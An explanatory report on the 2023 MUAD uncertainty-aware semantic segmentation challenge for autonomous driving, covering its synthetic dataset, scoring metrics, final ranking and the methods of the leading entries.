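# The UNCV 2023 robust semantic segmentation challenge on the MUAD dataset: task, entries and results

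## The task, the dataset and the scoring

The MUAD challenge was a computer-vision contest that ran from May to August 2023. Entrants wrote programs that labelled every pixel of a rendered street scene and attached a confidence score to each label. The scenes came from MUAD (Multiple Uncertainties for Autonomous Driving), a synthetic dataset. The contest was part of the workshop on Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision (UNCV) at the 2023 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), which met in Paris that October.

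Semantic segmentation means giving each pixel of an image a class, such as road, pavement, person or sky. A neural network learns to do this from labelled images and can then label new camera images. A self-driving car needs something like these labels to know where it can go.

Segmentation networks have trouble with images unlike their training set. Rain, snow or fog over a street of familiar objects can cause a distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. Even in clear weather, a street may contain an out-of-distribution (OOD) object, such as a cow when the training set had no label for cows. An ordinary segmentation network cannot abstain, so it labels the cow as a car, vegetation or, in the worst case, road.

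The label alone is therefore a poor guide, and the car also needs a measure of how confident the network is in it. Segmentation networks compute a probability for every class at every pixel, and the probability of the winning class can serve as a rough confidence score. If that score dropped reliably for the cow, the car could slow down or call for a human driver, but often it does not drop. The organisers' page, *MUAD Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2023), cites the overconfidence of deep networks as the motivation for the contest, and UNCV (2023) stated more generally that most current vision models cannot reason about the confidence of their predictions.

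### Who ran the contest, and why

Xuanlong Yu, of Paris-Saclay University and ENSTA Paris, ran the contest on CodaLab, a public server for scientific competitions. According to CodaLab's *MUAD Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2023), submissions opened on 1 May 2023 and closed on 14 August. The original deadline was 11 August, but the server stalled that day. In *Server Evaluation Time*, a thread on the contest forum, Shyam671 (2023) reported that a submission had gone unscored for two hours, when scoring normally took three to five minutes. Yu extended the deadline by three days that afternoon. The top teams then had until 18 August to send a short account of their methods for a joint paper.

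Gianni Franchi, also of ENSTA Paris, had a leading role in the dataset. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, and a footnote marks Franchi and Yu as equal contributors. *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reported the outcome of the contest. Franchi is the last of its 37 authors, 25 of whom were entrants describing their own methods, so the paper's judgements are those of a large group rather than Franchi's alone.

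The organisers wanted to test segmentation in bad weather together with the detection of OOD objects, which few earlier benchmarks had combined. The first ACDC challenge, held at a CVPR 2022 workshop, tested segmentation in bad weather but, as Yu and colleagues point out, not the detection of OOD objects. Benchmarks for OOD objects were mostly set in fair weather, and some were very small. The comparison table in Franchi and colleagues lists 100 images for RoadAnomaly21 and 327 for RoadObstacle21. One earlier dataset, BDD Anomaly, did combine fog, rain, snow and night with OOD objects, but it had only 810 images and two OOD classes. MUAD offered this combination on a larger scale and with control over how bad the weather was.

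### The images

MUAD has 10,413 images: 3,420 for training, 492 for validation (checking a network during development) and 6,501 for testing. Each is 1024 by 2048 pixels. A rendering engine produced all of them by simulating how light travels through the scene and into a model of the camera sensor, including how the sensor converts photons into electrons. The engine simulates each raindrop individually, with sizes and falling speeds that match observations of real rain, and models fog as a volume that scatters light. The street scenes use around 300 models of people and 150 of vehicles.

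Real images of this sort are rare and expensive. Franchi and colleagues cite 3.3 hours of annotation per image for ACDC, a dataset of real photographs, whereas a renderer produces the labels along with the image. Rendering also let the designers set the weather at two levels of severity, "medium" and "high". They chose these levels by eye because they knew of no standard scale for the severity of weather in a driving scene, so the levels don't correspond to any physical unit.

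Rain, snow, fog and OOD objects appear only in the test images. Six of the seven test subsets each combine one weather level (clear, medium or severe) with the presence or absence of OOD objects. The seventh has 102 otherwise normal images with the sun directly overhead. About 64% of the test images have bad weather and about 71% have OOD objects. Night scenes make up about a third of the images in each set, so darkness alone should not be much of a departure from the training data.

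The designers withheld nine classes from training: train, motorcycle, bicycle, bear, cow, deer, moose, food stand and garbage bag. Shyam671 (2023), in *Dataset*, another forum thread, pointed out that the bicycle label did occur in the training and validation images. Yu replied that the organisers knew of a few cases, that these totalled fewer than 500 pixels, and that the same thing happens in real datasets. The two sets together contain about eight billion pixels, so bicycles were effectively unlabelled.

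Yu also explained in the reply why two further classes had no training examples. Riders were missing because bicycles and motorcycles count as OOD, and buses because they look so much like trains. The class list in ENSTA-U2IS-AI's *MUAD*, the dataset's code repository, has 21 entries. Five of them cover the withheld classes, though one of the five also includes trash cans, which are not among the paper's nine withheld classes. Without riders and buses, a network has fourteen classes left to learn.

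The most common OOD objects in MUAD are bicycles, motorcycles and trains, which appear in 2,816, 2,615 and 2,240 images respectively across the whole dataset. All the animals together appear in 603 images, and the food stands, trash cans and garbage bags in 352. Doing well at OOD detection on MUAD therefore depends largely on detecting these three most common classes, which are ordinary sights in a city and count as OOD only because the designers left them out of the training data.

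The design also rests on a hypothesis about the sources of uncertainty. Franchi and colleagues link bad weather to aleatoric uncertainty (from randomness in the world and the sensor) and unfamiliar classes to epistemic uncertainty (from the limits of the training data). The first link is debatable, because more rainy training images would presumably reduce the errors in rain, and uncertainty that shrinks with more data is usually classed as epistemic. The contest's scoring does not depend on how this uncertainty is classified.

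### What entrants received and sent back

Entrants downloaded the training and validation images with labels and the test images without labels. The organisers drew the contest's test images at random from MUAD's test set and promised to release their labels after the contest. They also published a starting point, *DeepLabV3Plus MUAD Pytorch*, with a trained network and an example script for making a submission.

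For each test image, entrants submitted two full-resolution maps, one with a class label for every pixel and the other, the confidence map, with a score for every pixel. The two maps could come from different networks. The score did not have to be a probability, although one of the five measures makes sense only if it is.

The organisers' baseline used DeepLabV3+, a standard convolutional segmentation network, with a ResNet101 backbone (the part that turns pixels into features). It chose the most probable class at each pixel and used that class's probability as the confidence.

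### The five measures

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) grades the class map. For a single class, let TP be the number of pixels that rightly received the class, FP the number that wrongly received it, and FN the number that belong to the class but received another label. Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

and mIoU is the average over the classes. Suppose a scene has 1,000 person pixels, and a network finds 900 of them but also paints 300 pixels of road as person. Its IoU for the class is 900 / (900 + 300 + 100), or 0.69, even though it found 90% of the person. Every class has the same weight, so good work on road and sky cannot make up for failures on poles and traffic signs.

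Expected calibration error (ECE) tests whether stated confidence agrees with the share of labels that are correct. Sort all N pixels into bins by confidence, so that, for instance, every pixel between 0.8 and 0.9 lands in the same bin. For bin k, which holds nₖ pixels, let aₖ be the share of correct labels and cₖ the average confidence. Then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

If pixels with a confidence of about 0.9 are classified correctly only 60% of the time, their bin has a gap of 0.3, which is weighted by the bin's share of the pixels. The contest reported a mean value, mECE, where zero is perfect. The formula doesn't work for confidence scores on an arbitrary scale, so the results table lists "NA" for entries that used them.

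The remaining measures assess how well the confidence map detects OOD pixels. A pixel is flagged as OOD if its confidence is below a chosen threshold. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of OOD pixels that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels that are flagged. Raising the threshold increases both rates.

AUROC (mAUROC in the contest) is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. It depends only on the order of the scores and equals the probability that a randomly drawn OOD pixel has lower confidence than a randomly drawn ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance level. AUPR (mAUPR) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of flagged pixels that are OOD. A detector that flags pixels at random gets an AUPR equal to the share of OOD pixels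 in the data, which may be a few per cent. The last measure, mFPR, is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD pixels, so lower is better.

Yu and colleagues used mAUROC for the final ranking, reasoning that a method might gain on one measure by losing on another. As a result, neither the accuracy of the class map nor calibration affected an entry's place.

Sources disagree about what the "m" averages over. Yu and colleagues write that all the means run across all pixels. *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.segmentation.seg_binary_auroc*, documentation from the same ENSTA group's TorchUncertainty library, describes MUAD's convention as computing an AUROC for each image and then averaging over images, so a scene with one distant deer counts as much as a scene with a train across half the frame. The same program scored every entry, so the comparison between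 entrants was fair either way. The ambiguity matters more for anyone converting the scores into numbers of pixels.

### How hard the images are

Franchi and colleagues tested a DeepLabV3+ network on each subset separately. Its ResNet50 backbone was smaller than the contest baseline's. They again used the top class probability as the confidence score.

| Test subset | Images | mIoU | ECE | AUROC | AUPR | FPR at 95% recall |
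|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 551 | 68.90% | 0.0138 | – | – | – |
| Medium weather | 605 | 38.77% | 0.3238 | – | – | – |
| Severe weather | 602 | 22.51% | 0.4567 | – | – | – |
| OOD objects, clear | 1,668 | 57.32% | 0.0607 | 0.8624 | 0.2604 | 0.3943 |
| OOD objects, medium weather | 1,552 | 31.84% | 0.3078 | 0.6349 | 0.1185 | 0.6746 |
| OOD objects, severe weather | 1,421 | 18.94% | 0.4356 | 0.6023 | 0.1073 | 0.7547 |

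Severe weather degrades the class map much more than OOD objects do. mIoU falls from 68.90% on normal images to 57.32% with OOD objects alone, 22.51% with severe weather alone and 18.94% with both. Severe weather also worsens calibration, increasing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from little more than one percentage point on normal images to about 46, presumably because confidence stays high while accuracy falls sharply.

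OOD detection also gets much worse in bad weather. AUROC drops from 0.8624 in clear conditions to 0.6023 in severe weather, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. A likely reason is that fog and rain make ordinary surfaces look unusual too, and the top class probability does not distinguish these surfaces from OOD objects. A good entry had to tell a pavement half hidden by fog from a moose.

Two standard remedies helped unevenly. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. MC dropout runs one network several times, with random parts of it switched off, and averages those runs. On OOD objects in severe weather, an ensemble of DeepLabV3+ networks reached an AUROC of 0.6101, hardly better than the single network, while MC dropout reached 0.6864. In the same tests, an ensemble of SegFormer-B0 networks, which are small transformers, had the best AUROC of all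 in clear conditions (0.8843) but the worst of all in severe weather (0.5939), below a single SegFormer-B0 (0.6564). At least on these images, performance in clear conditions was a poor predictor of performance in severe weather.

None of these figures can be applied directly to the contest, because it used a different backbone for its baseline and drew its images from across the test set. The same caution applies to the mIoU of 82.66% that *DeepLabV3Plus MUAD Pytorch* lists for the organisers' trained ResNet101 network. The repository does not specify which images were used, but they were presumably clear-weather ones, since the baseline scored only 36.90% in the contest.

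### What a false positive rate means in pixels

If 2% of 1,000,000 pixels are OOD, there are 20,000 OOD pixels and 980,000 ordinary ones. (The 2% is an assumption for illustration, and the true share varies from scene to scene.) A detector that catches 95% of the OOD pixels finds 19,000. At 0.1499, the lowest mFPR of any entry, it also flags about 147,000 ordinary pixels. Its precision, the share of flagged pixels that are OOD, is then about 11%. At the baseline's mFPR of 0.5253, it flags about 515,000 ordinary pixels, and its precision is under 4%.

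The same arithmetic explains how AUROC can be high while AUPR is low. AUROC is built from the true and false positive rates, each calculated within its own group of pixels, so it is unaffected by ordinary pixels outnumbering OOD pixels 49 to 1. Precision depends heavily on that ratio. In this example, at least half of the flagged pixels are OOD only if the false positive rate stays below about 2%. That range is one-fiftieth of the width of the AUROC plot, so it can add at most about 0.02 to the area. A detector can do badly there and still have an AUROC above 0.9. The 2022 network shows a mild case of this on the clear-weather OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.8624 and an AUPR of 0.2604.

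Catching 95% of OOD pixels is a demanding requirement, so the 11% alone is not enough to judge the best entries. A system that only had to catch half of those pixels could use a stricter threshold and raise fewer false alarms, and AUPR takes such thresholds into account. The location of false alarms also matters for driving. Flags scattered along the outlines of buildings are a minor nuisance, but the same number in a solid patch on the road ahead could trigger an emergency stop. None of the five measures distinguishes between these cases.

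## The final ranking and the two leading entries

By the deadline, 73 teams had registered and the server had received more than 700 submissions. Publishing a rank was optional. The final table in Yu and colleagues has 19 rows, including the organisers' baseline. Another row, from the user NathLaMenace, matches the baseline to four decimal places on all five measures, so it is probably the organisers' example output, submitted unchanged. Of the remaining 17 entries, 16 beat the baseline.

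The table below gives the first nine places and the baseline. Higher is better for mAUROC, mAUPR and mIoU, and lower is better for mFPR and mECE.

| Rank | User | mAUROC | mIoU | mAUPR | mFPR | mECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zuoyi | 0.9516 | 0.4887 | 0.6053 | 0.1722 | NA |
| 2 | arui | 0.9515 | 0.5123 | 0.6379 | 0.1499 | 0.0726 |
| 3 | bee | 0.9149 | 0.5340 | 0.6072 | 0.2230 | 0.0698 |
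| 4 | MahouShoujo | 0.9094 | 0.3837 | 0.3520 | 0.2391 | NA |
| 5 | rac | 0.8510 | 0.6454 | 0.4435 | 0.3983 | 0.0603 |
| 6 | zachtian | 0.8393 | 0.3274 | 0.2196 | 0.3850 | 0.1075 |
| 7 | Tonnia | 0.8393 | 0.4599 | 0.2745 | 0.4196 | NA |
| 8 | drop08 | 0.8356 | 0.4558 | 0.2502 | 0.3898 | 0.0942 |
| 9 | Shyam671 | 0.8341 | 0.3817 | 0.3038 | 0.3091 | 0.0531 |
| 17 | Baseline | 0.7337 | 0.3690 | 0.1790 | 0.5253 | 0.2880 |

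The winning entry beat the runner-up by 0.0001 in AUROC. Out of 10,000 random pairs of an out-of-distribution (OOD) pixel and an ordinary one, the winner would put about 484 in the wrong order, the runner-up 485 and the baseline 2,663. The runner-up did better than the winner on every other measure for which both have a score. A clear gap separates these two entries from the next two, and another separates fourth place from fifth.

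Both leading teams, eleven people in all, came from the Key Laboratory of Intelligent Perception and Image Understanding at Xidian University in China. Their methods have much in common, so their agreement on points such as simulated weather is weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated groups.

Yu and colleagues do not describe the entries in third and fourth place. The descriptions of the other leading entries are brief and sometimes ambiguous, perhaps because the organisers, on their page *MUAD Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, asked top teams for only "a short paragraph".

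### The winner's networks and training data

Yi Zuo and five colleagues used three large networks. Two used Mask2Former, which proposes regions of the image and assigns a class to each. One of these had Swin-L, a transformer, as its backbone, and the other had InternImage-H, a convolutional network. The third network was Segformer, a transformer that classifies each pixel separately, with its MiT-B5 backbone.

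The team trained all three for 200,000 steps on Cityscapes, a dataset of real street photographs, and then continued training on MUAD. They chose Cityscapes because its classes largely overlap with MUAD's. The shared classes, however, include trains, motorcycles and bicycles, which the contest treated as unfamiliar.

To prepare the networks for bad weather, Zuo's team added artificial rain, snow and darkness to the training images. For rain, they turned specks of random noise into slanted streaks, using a rotated diagonal matrix to set the angle and length. They blurred the streaks and blended them into the street scene. For night, they changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They also used standard alterations such as flips, crops and CutOut, which blanks out random patches.

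This rain is much cruder than MUAD's own, which the rendering engine simulates drop by drop. The choice of conditions is also slightly odd. The team's list omits fog, which occurs in the test images, but includes darkness, although about a third of MUAD's training images are already night scenes. The team reported no comparison of scores with and without the artificial weather, so its effect on the result is unknown.

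### Accuracy against OOD detection

Zuo's team noticed that mIoU gradually rose during training while mAUROC fell. They attributed this to the network fitting the known classes without adapting to the OOD ones. They gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. They probably saw the effect in the server's scores, since the training and validation images contain almost no OOD pixels on which to measure mAUROC.

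Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, found the same pattern in image classification and proposed a more specific cause. They tested networks' OOD detection throughout training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Detection peaked around epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then got worse even though accuracy on familiar images kept improving. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because the loss on familiar test images was still falling.

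The images that the networks learned only after epoch 60 were mostly atypical examples of their class. Zhu and colleagues argue that memorising these makes a network more confident about unusual images, including OOD ones. The equivalent on MUAD might be a pedestrian almost hidden behind a van. A network that has learned to label the few visible pixels with high confidence may be just as confident when it labels part of a moose. Nobody tested this explanation on the winner's networks, but it fits what the team saw.

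The conflict is less clear when comparing finished networks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 image classifiers that had the same architecture and training set but were trained differently. They tested each classifier with 21 OOD detection methods on eight OOD test sets. Up to the accuracy of the standard network (76.19%), more accurate classifiers tended to detect OOD images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was negative but very weak (−0.082), and it depended on the detection method. Some methods got markedly worse with the most accurate classifiers, while at least one did not.

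Some evidence comes from MUAD itself. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), which Franchi co-wrote, tested several versions of UNet, a convolutional segmentation network, on the clear-weather images. The plain network had an mIoU of 71.55% and an AUROC of 0.8134. BatchEnsemble, a form of ensemble that needs less computation, had the lowest mIoU (64.88%) but a higher AUROC (0.8336) than the plain network and the lowest false positive rate at 95% recall. BatchEnsemble's result resembles the winner's conflict, but a full deep ensemble had both the best mIoU (74.93%) and the best AUROC (0.8403).

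The winner's observation is credible for a single network as it trains longer, but it doesn't always hold. Combining several networks can apparently improve accuracy and OOD detection at the same time.

### The winner's class map

Zuo's team avoided the conflict by using different networks for the two maps. For the class map they wanted only accuracy, so they trained all three networks on MUAD for the full 200,000 steps.

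The team then combined the three networks' predictions by majority vote at each pixel. If all three networks chose different classes, the team used Segformer's choice.

This vote does not account for each network's confidence. Two networks that give road a slightly higher probability than pavement will outvote a third that gives pavement a probability near 1. Averaging the probabilities would account for confidence, but unlike voting, it requires the networks' scores to be on comparable scales. The resulting map had an mIoU of 0.4887, compared with 0.3690 for the baseline.

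### The winner's confidence map

For the confidence map, the team started again from the Cityscapes weights and only fine-tuned the networks on MUAD. They used a higher learning rate, hoping to keep the networks sensitive to OOD classes. They did not give the number of steps, but it was presumably well below 200,000.

Segformer's confidence maps looked like noise and did not show the outlines of objects clearly, yet its mAUROC was very high. This is possible because even a noisy map can give most OOD pixels lower confidence than ordinary ones. Mask2Former's maps had clean regions with sharp edges but a lower mAUROC.

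*Mask2Anomaly* (2023) similarly reports that the top class probability of an unmodified Mask2Former detected unfamiliar objects poorly. However, *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) found that region-based networks improved several existing OOD scores. The choice of score may therefore matter as much as the architecture.

Zuo's team tried to get the benefit of both kinds of map. They used Segformer's as the background and laid a combined Mask2Former map over parts of it. To combine the confidences a and b of the two Mask2Former networks at a pixel, they took the reciprocal of each, added the two, and took the reciprocal of the sum:

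f = 1 / (1/a + 1/b) = ab / (a + b)

The smaller of the two numbers dominates, so low confidence from one network is enough to lower the fused value f. Wherever f was below 0.6, it replaced Segformer's confidence. This seems intended to keep Segformer's value by default and override it where the Mask2Former networks have low confidence.

The arithmetic doesn't work as printed, however. If a and b are both between 0 and 1, f can never be more than 0.5.

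| Case | a | b | f, as printed | 2f (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both confident | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| One doubtful | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Both doubtful | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Every fused value would then be below 0.6, and the Mask2Former map would replace Segformer's better-scoring map across the whole image. The conference proceedings version of Yu and colleagues' paper has the same steps and thresholds, so this is not just a slip in a preprint.

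The description may leave out a factor of two. Doubling f gives the harmonic mean, shown in the last column, and makes 0.6 a sensible threshold. Segformer's value is then kept where both networks have high confidence and replaced where either has low confidence.

The other possibility is that the scores were not on a scale from 0 to 1. The winner's mECE is listed as "NA", the mark for unnormalised scores, which supports this. The seventh-ranked entry also has "NA", and it used an energy score, which is not a probability.

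Mask2Former can produce unnormalised scores. Nayal and colleagues explain that its score for a class at a pixel is a sum over many candidate regions, which a further function has to map to a value between 0 and 1. The baseline method in *MUSES* (2024), a paper on another driving dataset, normalises the masks before it computes a class confidence. Without normalisation, two overlapping regions that both count strongly as road can push the score for road above 1. If both networks gave a score of 1.5, f would be 0.75 and Segformer's value would stay.

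Even this does not fully explain the threshold. Nayal and colleagues found that an ordinary pixel typically gets a strong score from only one region, which would put its total near 1 and f near 0.5. Raw Mask2Former scores would then still fall below 0.6 across most of the image. The team may have rescaled the scores in some other way, or both explanations may be partly right. Anyone reproducing the entry would have to experiment with this step.

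### Cleaning up the regions

The winning team's last step, which they called region normalisation, made the confidence map more uniform within objects. They first smoothed areas with confidence below 0.6 using a mean filter, which replaces each pixel's value with the average of its neighbourhood. Then they divided the image into connected regions. If more than half of a region's pixels had confidence below 0.4, they treated the region as an OOD object and gave every pixel in it the region's lowest confidence.

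Suppose a cow covers 1,000 pixels. The confidence is 0.2 at 700 of them and 0.7 at the other 300, where its flank looks like a wall. Flagging 95% of the cow's pixels requires a threshold above 0.7, which also flags every ordinary pixel with a confidence of 0.7 or less. The region step lowers the confidence to 0.2 across the whole cow, so a threshold just above 0.2 is enough.

In fog, the same rule can turn an entire pavement into a false alarm. If slightly more than half of a hazy pavement has confidence below 0.4, the rule lowers all of it to its lowest value. The uncertainty about scale also affects the thresholds. With the fusion formula as printed, if two networks each assigned a stretch of road 79% confidence, the fused value would be just under 0.4, so ordinary road could easily count as an OOD object.

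Zuo's team wrote that the fusion improved mAUROC dramatically and that they added the region step to raise it further. They gave no figures for either, so readers can't tell how much of the lead over the baseline came from the networks and how much from this post-processing.

### The runner-up

Rui Peng and four colleagues also trained three architectures: Mask2Former, Segformer and UperNet, which combines image features at several scales. They added rain, snow and fog of varying strength to the training images, along with the usual flips, crops, rotations and changes of brightness. They chose these alterations after studying the training and validation sets and the test images, which entrants had without labels.

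They trained on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and processed two images per step at 512 by 1024 pixels, a quarter of the original pixel count. To limit overfitting, they stopped training after at most 90,000 steps for Mask2Former, 80,000 for Segformer and 26,800 for UperNet, or about 53, 47 and 16 passes through the 3,420 training images.

Peng's team saved results from each network at different stages of training. They first tried fusing results from different networks but were not satisfied with the scores, so they instead averaged several results from the same network, apparently from those different stages. They did not specify which of the three architectures they used for the final entry or how many results they averaged.

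Averaging predictions from different training stages can help with OOD objects because those predictions may differ. Suppose one stage gives a pixel on a moose a probability of 0.8 for car and 0.1 for vegetation, and a later stage gives 0.2 for car and 0.7 for vegetation. The average is 0.5 for car and 0.4 for vegetation, so the confidence is 0.5, lower than at either stage. On a familiar stretch of road, the two stages would probably give similar predictions and the confidence would stay high.

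The idea resembles a method from *Snapshot Ensembles* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) for getting an ensemble by training only one network. That method raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles, so that the network settles into several different solutions, and saves a copy at each. Peng's team did not mention cycles, so their copies may have been more alike. In any case, *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out that early copies are more diverse but less accurate than late ones, which tend to make the same mistakes.

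Averaging may also have protected the team from stopping training at an unlucky point. Experiments in *Average of Pruning* (2023) showed that AUROC for OOD detection varied sharply between neighbouring checkpoints late in training, and that model averaging made it much steadier.

More surprisingly, mixing different networks did worse. In the image-classification experiments of *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), snapshot ensembles beat a single network on accuracy and calibration but lost to ensembles of separately trained networks. Those results do not directly contradict Peng's, since his team mixed three architectures that may have differed greatly in quality and whose scores may not have been comparable. If Segformer gives a moose 0.3 and a foggy pavement 0.6, it correctly ranks the moose as less familiar. But if UperNet gives them 0.8 and 0.4, the averages are 0.55 and 0.50, and the moose ranks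 as more familiar.

Peng's team obtained both the class map and the confidence map from the averaged results, without a separate network for each. Their mAUROC still almost equaled the winner's, and their mIoU was higher. Separate networks were evidently not the only way around the conflict that Zuo's team had noticed. The shorter training may have helped, since according to Zhu and colleagues the late stages of training harm OOD detection, but the two entries differ in too many other ways to be sure.

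## Five other approaches to weather, unfamiliar objects and calibration

Five research groups took fifth to ninth place, and Yu and colleagues describe all their methods. These teams had mAUROC scores between 0.8341 and 0.8510, well below the two Xidian entries. However, three of them published scores with and without parts of their method, which neither leading team did.

### Fifth place: two biased networks

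Segmentation networks tend to label an unfamiliar object as a class they saw often in training. In *Biased Class disagreement*, Alcover-Couso, SanMiguel and Escudero-Viñolo used this tendency to detect OOD objects. They trained one network to favour the label "car" and another to favour "person". If the first labels a pixel as car and the second labels the same pixel as person, the method treats that pixel as part of an OOD object.

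The bias comes from the choice of training images. About half the time, the car network trains on an image that contains a car, and otherwise on one chosen by a rule that favours rare classes. The team also tried a bias towards bikes, but that network's mIoU was only 0.0973, compared with 0.5309 for the car network and 0.3871 for the person network. Almost no bicycles are labelled in MUAD's training images, so the bike network had very little to learn from.

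To adapt to bad weather, both networks also learned from the unlabelled test images, which showed MUAD's own rain and fog rather than an imitation. A "teacher" network labelled these images, and a "student" network trained on the teacher's labels alongside the real ones. The teacher's weights were a running average of the student's.

Suppose the car network labels a cow as car with a confidence of 0.9, and the person network labels it as person, also with 0.9. Averaging the two networks' probabilities would give a confidence of roughly 0.5. The team's rule instead subtracts the average confidence from 1, which gives 0.1. Oddly, the cow would get a higher confidence, 0.7, if each network's confidence were only 0.3. The rule also misses any object that both networks give the same label, such as a food stand that both label as a building.

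The team compared the pair with their best single network, which was a car network:

| Method | mAUROC | mIoU | mAUPR | mFPR | mECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 0.7925 | 0.5795 | 0.4029 | 0.4934 | 0.0703 |
| Two networks with the disagreement rule | 0.8510 | 0.6454 | 0.4435 | 0.3983 | 0.0603 |

All five measures improved, and the mIoU was the highest in the contest. The team reported no test of the two networks averaged without the disagreement rule. The rule changes confidence rather than labels, so the gain in mIoU presumably comes from the averaging, and some of the gain in mAUROC may too. Another of the team's tables shows a larger gain for this step, from 0.7616 to 0.8510, but the network that scored 0.7616 apparently lacked a later improvement to the teacher's labels.

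The team's other tests show that a network can have a fairly low mFPR, the false positive measure they focused on, while labelling almost nothing correctly. Label smoothing trains a network towards less extreme probabilities. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, mAUROC rose from 0.7091 to 0.7738 and mIoU fell slightly, from 0.5309 to 0.5022. With a weight of 1, mFPR fell to 0.4021, better than the best single network's, but mIoU dropped to 0.0026.

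The Madrid entry by Alcover-Couso and colleagues officially placed fifth in the MUAD challenge, although they wrote that their method had won by a large margin. Their leaderboard, dated 18 July 2023 in a footnote, was from four weeks before submissions closed. Four teams overtook them by the deadline, and the second-best score on that leaderboard, 0.7673, was enough only for eleventh place. Readers could easily take the claim at face value because this is the only one of the five entries with its own paper in the workshop proceedings, which CVF's *Uncertainty Estimation for Computer Vision* (2023) lists.

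### Sixth place: snow, hard pixels and a new backbone

Hanlin Tian and three colleagues kept the baseline's DeepLabV3+ design but changed the training images, the loss and the backbone. They added artificial snow to 10% of the images, using white specks of different sizes for near and distant flakes, a slight vertical blur to imitate falling, and colder colours. They left out rain and fog because they lacked time.

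The team's loss function ignored pixels whose cross-entropy loss was below a threshold, so training concentrated on the pixels that the network classified least well. The cross-entropy loss at a pixel is −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A road pixel with p = 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05 and would be ignored, while a pixel on a pole half hidden by snow, with p = 0.1, has a loss of about 2.3 and would count. This should help with unclear parts of the scene. It could also make the network more confident about unusual-looking pixels in general, which would harm OOD detection if Zhu and colleagues are right about memorised examples.

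Replacing the ResNet backbone with Xception, another convolutional network, raised mAUROC from 0.7861 to 0.8281. This is the only change with its own before-and-after score. The final entry scored 0.8393, and the team did not explain the remaining difference. The entry's mIoU was 0.3274, below the baseline's 0.3690, so the better OOD detection came with a less accurate class map.

Later work suggests that training with simple image alterations may make a network worse at detecting unfamiliar objects. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on the contest's 240-image test set. They trained a DeepLabV3+ network on Cityscapes, with and without alterations such as colour changes and blur. The alterations left mIoU almost unchanged (29.47% without, 29.42% with) but raised the false positive rate at 95% recall from 72.78% to 81.08%. Learning to stay confident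 on altered images may also make a network confident about unfamiliar objects. The sixth-placed entry used artificial snow and different training data, so this result doesn't show that the snow hurt its performance.

### Seventh place: adapting to each image

Zhitong Gao and Xuming He, of ShanghaiTech University, used the organisers' released DeepLabV3+ network instead of training their own. They adjusted it to each test image and replaced the top class probability with an energy score.

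The adjustment concerns batch normalisation. Layers of this kind rescale the features inside a network by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. They normally use values recorded during training, in this case in clear weather. Fog changes the features, so the recorded values no longer fit. For a test image x, Gao and He mixed the recorded mean μʳ and standard deviation σʳ with the image's own values, μ(x) and σ(x):

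μ̂ = α · μ(x) + (1 − α) · μʳ

σ̂² = α · σ²(x) + (1 − α) · (σʳ)²

If a feature's mean was 2 in training but is 1 in a foggy image, the layer uses a mean of 1.2 when α = 0.8.

The weight α is meant to be the probability that the image shows unfamiliar weather. Gao and He measured how far the image's feature statistics were from the recorded ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They averaged it over the layers and used a sigmoid function to turn the result into a number between 0 and 1. As described, α could never be below 0.5, even in perfect weather, because a KL divergence is never negative and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. In *ATTA*, a fuller paper on the method, Gao, Yan and He (2023) avoid this problem by shifting and rescaling the divergence before applying the sigmoid. The contest entry probably did the same.

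The energy score uses the network's logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. If ηₙ is the logit for class n at a pixel, the score is

log Σₙ exp(ηₙ)

and a low value suggests an OOD pixel. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −4, with the top class above 0.999 in both cases. The energy scores are about 10 and 5, so the second pixel stands out as less familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, the 2020 paper that proposed the score, has a real example of this: *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) reports top probabilities of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, but scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

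Gao and He gave no separate results for the two steps. Their final mAUROC was 0.8393, compared with 0.7337 for the baseline, and their mIoU was 0.4599, compared with 0.3690. The energy score affects only the confidence map, so if the released network is the one used for the baseline, as it probably is, the whole gain in mIoU came from the batch normalisation step.

Experiments in the fuller paper also suggest that, in bad weather, this step matters more than the energy score. Gao and colleagues added smog, colour shifts and blur to a set of street photographs with pasted-in objects. AUROC fell from 0.9236 to 0.7085 for the top class probability and from 0.9590 to 0.7402 for the energy score. The energy score was better in both conditions but fell by about as much. With the full ATTA method, its AUROC on the altered photographs recovered to 0.9541.

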